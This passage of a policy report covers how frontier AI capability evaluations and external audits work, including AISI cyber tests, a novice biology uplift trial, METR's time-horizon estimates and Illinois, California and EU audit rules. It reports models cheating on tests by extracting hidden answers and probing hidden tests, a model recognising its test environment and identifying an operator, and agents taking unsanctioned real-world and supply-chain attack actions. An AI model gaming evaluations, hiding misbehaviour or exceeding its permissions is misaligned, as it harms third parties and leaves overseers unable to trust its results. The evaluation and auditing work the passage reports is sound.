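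For some older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs up to 100 million, so part of the change in the average between those budgets may come from having fewer runs.

A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. The budget therefore strongly affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

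AISI has reason to keep using the lower figure, because testing every model with the same small budget lets it compare new models with old ones. Without a cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the lower figure may be a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if it is good for tracking a trend.

Extra tokens raise scores more on some benchmarks than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the average score rose by 11.7 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Feedback also made a difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told after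 each attempt whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't.

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, so it is realistic to test a model's cyber ability with plenty of computing and feedback. Laboratory feedback can take days, so a longer conversation with a chatbot may help less there.

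The right budget also depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what a well-resourced group could do, while results at low budgets show what people with little money could do. They recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against compute, along with the other choices made in the test. Readers could then see how the verdict changes with the assumed attacker.

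### Defences that the simulation leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders, lacks much of the security software that real companies use, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI's High level concerns reasonably well-defended targets, so even completing the simulation in all 10 of 10 attempts would not show whether a model had reached that level in this way. An evaluator would have to decide how much the simulation's missing defences matter, or build a harder one. AISI is adding monitoring and real-time responses to its tests.

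RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In RAND's experiments, one model built on another model's progress in a target system, which saved time and money. A test that gives every model a fresh network wouldn't reveal this, and could underestimate what an attacker can do with several models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

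For biology, a model's answers matter less than what people can do with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which tested what novices could do with LLM help in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

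Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless and carried a fluorescent marker. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

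The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If the internet group's 6.6% were exact, the upper end would be a success rate of about 17% with AI.

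The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore not evidence that a model gives no meaningful help.

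Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

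The AI group may not have got as much help from the models as it could have. Forty per cent of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models themselves often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the central tasks.

The trial can't establish how much later models help. By the time the results came out in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. A model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences might remove one of the main obstacles participants faced, and novices may also become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

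It can't establish the full risk from the 2025 models either, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one process, as a real attacker would.

Some of the trial's lessons carry over. High scores on written biology tests don't guarantee that a novice can do the work, and tracking intermediate steps can reveal help from a model that completion rates miss. An evaluator can also approximate OpenAI's 2021 baseline as the researchers did for the internet group, by blocking chatbots and AI-written search answers. Only 4 of the 76 people in that group later reported occasional use of AI for the study.

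Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow. Participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results came out almost six months after the last session. Until results were available, a developer that releases models every few months would have to rely on written tests or smaller studies, or add safeguards without them.

### Three time horizons for one model

To assess whether a model can automate AI research, evaluators often measure the length of the software tasks it can complete. In June, METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests advanced models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR obtained three very different estimates, depending on how it treated the model's cheating.

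| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software.

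How an evaluator scores cheating can change the result. Suppose N-3 attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30% (6 of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 50% (6 of 12) if the evaluator leaves out runs with cheating, and 70% (14 of 20) if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so these tasks would be beyond N-3's horizon under the first scoring rule, exactly at it under the second, and well within it under the third.

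Counting a run as a success when the model stole the answer overstates its research ability, because it hasn't done the work. But counting the run as a failure may understate that ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions but discards data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this left METR with no results on several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

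Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few disputed runs can greatly change the estimate.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. An outside evaluator can therefore judge whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold even when its main test fails, although in this case OpenAI had supplied the other benchmark scores.

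### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

A company can also meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research if the pace of progress doubles, which doesn't require testing any individual model. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation behind Anthropic's November 2026 announcement that it had met the threshold, because Anthropic hasn't said which index of progress it used.

Anterola and colleagues propose a procedure that outsiders could follow. An evaluator chooses a measure of AI progress, establishes the normal trend, and checks whether a new model breaks it. Evaluators could disagree at every stage, as AISI's figures for cyber ability show. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

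Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump. AISI's trend also depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, it is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Two evaluators using the same models and tasks could therefore disagree about whether progress had doubled.

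Even an undisputed doubling wouldn't show that AI had helped cause it, because a company could also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more researchers. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need to know how much work the models do inside the company and how quickly the research would have gone without them. The company can observe the first but only estimate the second, and an outsider with access only to the finished model can't do either.

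### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used the wrong tools, stopped too soon or made a mistake.

Suppose an evaluator thinks N-3 is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or lack it. The test detects the ability in 60% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. If the test reports the ability in N-3, the probability that N-3 has it rises from 50% to 92%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 30%. With better elicitation, the test might detect the ability in 95% of models that have it, and a negative result would then lower the probability to 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why evaluators who want to rule out an ability have to work so hard to elicit it.

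Weak elicitation is the most common reason a model fails a test it could have passed. AISI notes that a pass rate doesn't show whether a model would solve more tasks with better tools or prompts, and that bugs in a test can stop a model that would otherwise succeed. To find such problems, it has begun reading records of what models do during a test as well as counting successes. Small compute budgets can also cause these failures. AISI's study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models.

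A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Evaluators can no longer assume that a model will show its full abilities, although recognising a test doesn't mean that it will hide them.

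METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI and METR would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators couldn't determine from the usual pre-release tests whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

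Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close together for the results to separate them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. That is strong evidence that the model can do tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show the limit of the model's ability, so an evaluator couldn't use the set to argue that the model is below some higher threshold.

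METR (2026) observes in a July note on measuring ability that many benchmarks based on human performance also stop being useful as models get very good. Longer tasks would help, but timing experts on a week's work is expensive, and AISI already has few human timings for its six longest tasks.

High scores can also mislead. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may cheat, which AISI says happened in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The simulation may be easier than a real attack. An evaluator can investigate a suspicious success by reading the record of the run, but can't learn from the record of a failure what the model would have done with better tools or more time.

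### What access an evaluator needs

How much a low score proves therefore depends largely on what the developer lets the evaluator do. A thorough evaluation requires:

- the version the developer will release, with notice of any later changes, since a new checkpoint can perform very differently
- a version without safeguards, because a refusal lowers a score without showing that the model lacks the ability
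- the model's unedited reasoning, which can reveal cheating or signs that the model has recognised the test
- the tools and instructions that the developer's own staff use to get the best results
- enough time and computing, since ten runs of The Last Ones can take a billion tokens and the biology trial took eight weeks of laboratory work
- the developer's internal test results, and reports of incidents during its own use of the model
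- a secure place to run dangerous tests
- freedom to publish the conclusions, including unfavourable ones

Evaluators need to test securely as much as developers do. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. An evaluator who removes a model's safeguards and gives it hacking tools needs stronger containment than an ordinary user does.

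METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a developer may provide voluntarily. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning and a guide to its own software for running the model. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk and told METR about internal incidents. This was enough for METR to find the cheating and explain why its own measurements were unreliable.

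METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR says the review didn't change any of the report's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore cautions readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

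## What do external auditors check, and what can they certify?

An external auditor can certify that a developer did what its safety framework and the law require. This means the developer ran the promised tests, compared the results with its own threshold and added the required safeguards. None of the American state laws requires an auditor to decide whether the threshold is set at the right level. Illinois is the only state that requires an audit, starting in 2028, and that audit covers only compliance. In the EU, the Commission can also challenge the threshold.

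### How a compliance review works

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices involved in these reviews. It uses "review" for a check that a company commissions voluntarily, whereas an "audit" is usually more formal and often concerns a legal duty.

Candidate auditors include large accounting firms, model evaluators such as METR, consultancies, security specialists and law firms. An accountant knows how to trace a decision through a company's records but may not recognise a badly run biology test, and an evaluator may have the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing one of the Big Four accounting firms with an evaluation firm or other specialists.

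Suppose Northmere has promised to run an uplift study before each release and to let its safety committee decide whether the release goes ahead. A reviewer could draw on four kinds of evidence:

- structural evidence, such as the framework and an organisation chart, which show that the committee exists
- procedural evidence, such as the internal report on the study, which shows how staff carried out the promise
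- operational evidence, such as staff interviews, which might reveal that the results arrived after the committee had voted
- technical evidence, such as test code and monitoring systems, which can show which version of N-3 the staff tested

A reviewer who saw only the first kind could confirm that Northmere had a sensible plan, but not that anyone followed it. Interviews matter because employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they haven't mentioned to senior managers.

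The reviewer then has to judge the company against its promises. The simplest way is to read the framework and form an overall judgement. Another is to break the framework into controls that the company either met or didn't, such as "the study finished before the committee met" and "the tested version was the released version". A third is to grade how mature each process is against a target level. Controls make it more likely that two reviewers will agree, but someone has to write them, and a reviewer who writes one for "meaningful help" has to define the term because the company didn't.

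Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
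| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to non-compliance | Carry on as planned | Hold back some actions until the company has fixed a few key areas | Hold back some actions until it has fixed the key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Yearly | Yearly |

The disclosure row matters most to outsiders. A company that failed a minimalist review could truthfully announce that an outside firm had reviewed it, and they could not tell that it had failed.

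### Full compliance with a weak threshold

A lax framework is easy to comply with. Suppose Northmere replaces "meaningful help" with a threshold of 40 percentage points of uplift on its planning task. N-3 raised the completion rate from 20% to 35%, an uplift of 15 points, which is well below that threshold.

| Northmere's promise | What it did | Compliance review | What an adequacy review would ask |
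|---|---|---|---|
| Run an uplift study before release | Ran it with two groups of graduates | Complied | Does a planning task say enough about laboratory work? |
| Add safeguards at 40 points of uplift | Measured 15 points and added none | Complied | Why 40, and how much risk remains at 39? |
| Have the safety committee decide on release | The committee approved it | Complied | Would the committee ever refuse? |
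| Publish and justify changes to the threshold within 30 days | Did so after 20 days | Complied | Is the justification convincing? |

If a model raised the completion rate from 20% to 59%, it would still need no extra safeguards under this threshold, and the auditor's clean report would be accurate.

An auditor can do part of an adequacy review by comparing a company with its peers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors compare a company's practices with industry best practice as well as with its own policies. If every other large developer added safeguards at 15 points, an auditor could report that Northmere's threshold of 40 was above the industry norm. That wouldn't establish that 15 is safe, and it wouldn't help if the whole industry had chosen weak thresholds.

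Vague wording is another difficulty for auditors. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI and its critics agreed on most of the facts but not on what the framework required. An auditor would have had to choose an interpretation before judging whether OpenAI had complied.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The enacted text, published by the Illinois General Assembly as Public Act 104-0538, has the same audit clauses as the engrossed bill.

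From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes large after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days from when it first qualifies to hire one. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day, so an auditor who started that January would find almost no record of compliance with it.

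The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't specify whether a consulting contract counts as one. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The act also doesn't prohibit the developer from using the same auditor indefinitely or hiring the auditor's staff afterwards.

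The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The clause doesn't mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary to check whether Northmere's test results are genuine, and Northmere could reply that a model and an employee aren't "materials". The act names nobody to settle such a dispute. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may forbid note-taking or copying.

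The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks and transparency
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the requirements
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

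The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so the auditor has to decide how much each promise in the framework matters. Suppose Northmere kept 38 of its 40 promises. Few people would object to a finding of substantial compliance if it had published one document a week late and misspelled a contact address in another. The same finding would be hard to defend if it had skipped the biology study and released N-3 without committee approval.

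The audit covers only the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so the act doesn't require the auditor to verify that every report arrived on time. The auditor can check whether Northmere followed its own process for identifying and responding to incidents, because the company's framework must describe that process.

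The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact the report on the same grounds as its other published documents, such as protecting trade secrets or national security. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests, which suggests legislators expected them to obtain one sometimes. But the audit clause gives them no right to an unredacted report, so the Attorney General would probably have to rely on investigative powers in other Illinois laws to get one.

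A bad audit report doesn't trigger a penalty by itself. Illinois's engrossed bill lets the Attorney General sue a large developer that fails to have an audit performed or to comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins gives the same figures for the law as signed. An audit report that describes a material deviation would give the Attorney General a starting point for a suit. A company that feared such a report might skip the audit and risk the first penalty, which for Northmere would be at most 0.05% of annual revenue.

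### Auditing a duty that has no benchmark

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but they don't define dangerous capability.

The EU has met a similar problem with online platforms. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent compliance audit every year. Some of the duties are open-ended, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks a platform has identified. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance.

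Several of the first audit reports, from late 2024, relied on the platform's own definitions of terms that the law left unclear. This gave the auditors something to measure against and put the definitions on record, where critics could dispute them. But it also made it easier for a platform with a loose definition to pass, and two platforms with the same verdict may have met different tests. The auditor of an AI framework is in much the same position, because the developer has written both the threshold and the tests for it.

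### California's registered auditors

SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and summarise how much outside evaluators were involved in testing a model. It can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors, but neither changes this.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", according to the chaptered text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation by January 1, 2028, covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or lets its cybersecurity lapse. Designated organisations report yearly to the agency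 and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance. The law doesn't require those reports to include findings about any developer.

The law expressly states that nobody has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, and the word "framework" is accurate enough. The main incentive to use the framework is that if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

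According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the definition counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits, alongside checks of compliance with state law. Such a standard could have given auditors something closer to an adequacy test. The enacted definition covers only internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law.

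AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of this kind without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Its independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- an auditor can't evaluate a system or process that it materially designed or operated for the company
- an individual can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit
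- an auditor can't assign someone who worked for the company on the audited subject in the previous 12 months

Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards. The audit report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its access. This helps readers judge how far to rely on a clean result, but the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. Members of the public will therefore rarely see an audit, though they can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency.

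Suppose Northmere commissions a voluntary audit of its compliance with SB 53 in 2029. The auditor must register, stay independent and record the limits of its work. If the auditor finds that Northmere skipped a promised test, it must tell Northmere, but neither law requires it to tell the state.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to verify the results. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The September laws improve the supply of qualified auditors but let companies decide whether to hire them.

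### The EU's power to inspect

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself instead of relying on an auditor hired by the provider. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can do this if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce these requests with fines.

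These powers let the AI Office judge whether a model's risk is acceptable, which an Illinois auditor can't do. If Northmere told the office that N-3 was 25 points below its biology threshold, the office could ask why the threshold was set at 40, test N-3 with a different task and conclude that the remaining risk was too high. But the Act doesn't oblige the office to evaluate any particular model, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year.

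Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also commit to using independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The company includes the evaluators' test results in its report to the AI Office.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary and light-touch, and the president called it "self-policing".

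The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside check, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. For the outside check, each company will work with an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company decides how these systems are meant to operate, so the auditor reviews compliance with the company's own standards. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires publication.

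Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. For now, a signatory could satisfy the third layer with either an annual visit from a firm that reads policies or a team of evaluators who work inside the company for months.

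The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit, because it is voluntary and so doesn't require independent audits or incident reporting. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if that document requires independent audits and incident reporting at least as strict as the state's.

| Arrangement | Is an outside check compulsory? | What the outsider can see | What the outsider decides | What the public gets |
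|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Whether the developer substantially complied | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 53 | No | Whatever the developer allows | Nothing under the law | Summary of outside evaluators' involvement |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Whatever the developer allows | Whether controls needed for state law are in place | Information about auditors |
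| EU AI Act | At the AI Office's discretion | Documents, the model and source code | Compliance, and whether to demand further safeguards | Little by right |
| White House accord | Promised, not enforceable | Left to each company | Whether controls work as intended | No promised publication |

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two auditors can both report compliance after doing very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor's conclusion relies on the company's own claims.

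| Level | Evidence and scope | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at company-level risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
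| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence may include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors need more evidence at higher levels. In Northmere's case, an auditor at the lowest level might accept the company's statement that it tested the same version of N-3 that it released. At the next level, the auditor might compare the tested and released versions and interview the staff who ran the study. An auditor could rule out that Northmere had hidden a worse set of results only at the highest level.

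The Illinois act doesn't specify an assurance level. It requires an assessment of internal controls, which fits the company-wide approach of AAL-2, but the actual level will depend on how auditors and developers interpret "reasonably necessary". In any case, auditors can't yet certify that a frontier developer hasn't deceived them, because the methods don't exist.

An audit also goes out of date. A developer may release several models between annual reports, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit report to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and they want new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, but Illinois requires only the annual audit.

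Outside reviews of frontier developers have so far been voluntary or limited in subject. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. Anthropic was also certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate gives some assurance about how the company protects its data, but none about whether Claude has crossed a weapons threshold. OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls.

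Model evaluators have examined narrower questions in more depth. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, covered a single model, and OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions. Access as deep as METR's is unusual. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so through private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

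### Objections to outside audits

The simplest objection to audits is their cost. The company pays the auditor's fee, and its managers, lawyers and researchers lose time to interviews and document requests. Some of these costs are the same for small and large companies. If an audit cost $4 million in total, that would be 0.2% of Northmere's revenue, 0.8% for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 20% for a laboratory that earns $20 million. Illinois deals with this by exempting smaller developers. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company can also reduce the burden by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and involving its lawyers early. For the developers Illinois covers, cost is a weak reason to have no audit, though it may be a good reason not to have the most thorough one every year.

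Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an auditor may learn where a company's security is weak or how it trains its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they report, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, dividing sensitive information among them and making them work in a secure room. Banks and cloud providers already admit outside security reviewers, who also find weaknesses the companies can fix.

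The precautions can also weaken an audit, because an auditor who can't copy documents or take notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding a year later. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documentation that supports their results for at least 10 years, while Illinois lets developers forbid auditors from keeping materials. A firm that wanted to audit Northmere under both states' laws would have to negotiate a way around this conflict, perhaps by having Northmere store the evidence under the auditor's seal.

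Critics also doubt that there are enough competent auditors, or any agreed way to recognise one. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a registry would encourage audits of inconsistent quality. A supporter, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. His comparison supports the bill's aim more than its timing, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply.

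The delayed start partly answers Bennett's objection. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Firms can also pool their skills, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors. But California's criteria for qualified auditors are due by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins. Bennett's objection is therefore strongest for the first round of Illinois audits, because developers may have to choose auditors before anyone has applied those criteria.

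The hardest objection to answer is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois and SB 813 both forbid fees that depend on the result, so Northmere can't pay a bonus for a clean report. But it can hire a more agreeable firm the following year, which gives an auditor that wants to keep a valuable client a reason to be lenient. Illinois doesn't require a developer to explain why it changed auditors.

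Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation. In California, the agency can similarly remove an auditor from its registry for breaking the rules. Developers would still pay their auditors under all of these measures. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models, which might include a levy on developers that a public body uses to appoint auditors. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act, but it leaves them to hire their own auditors.

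## What would make a developer's threshold auditable?

An auditor can check a developer against a threshold only if two competent people with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. Accountants have a formal test for this in ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking claims other than past financial results. Its full title is IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. (The IAASB is the board that writes international auditing standards.)

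In the standard, "criteria" are what an auditor measures against, and suitable criteria have five characteristics. The table applies these to OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks. That level, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

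| Characteristic | What it requires | OpenAI's High cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers of the audit report make decisions | Meets it: readers want to know whether a model can carry out attacks |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing likely to affect those decisions | Partly: the wording is broad but gives no budget, success rate or definition of a hardened target |
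| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results | Fails: two auditors can choose different networks and reach opposite results |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Doubtful: OpenAI wrote the threshold and chooses the tests |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the result | Partly: "operationally relevant" could mean several things |

The IAASB says vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests that auditors check for vagueness by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared". OpenAI's wording allows this, as in the earlier example where two evaluators tested N-3 on different networks and reached opposite verdicts.

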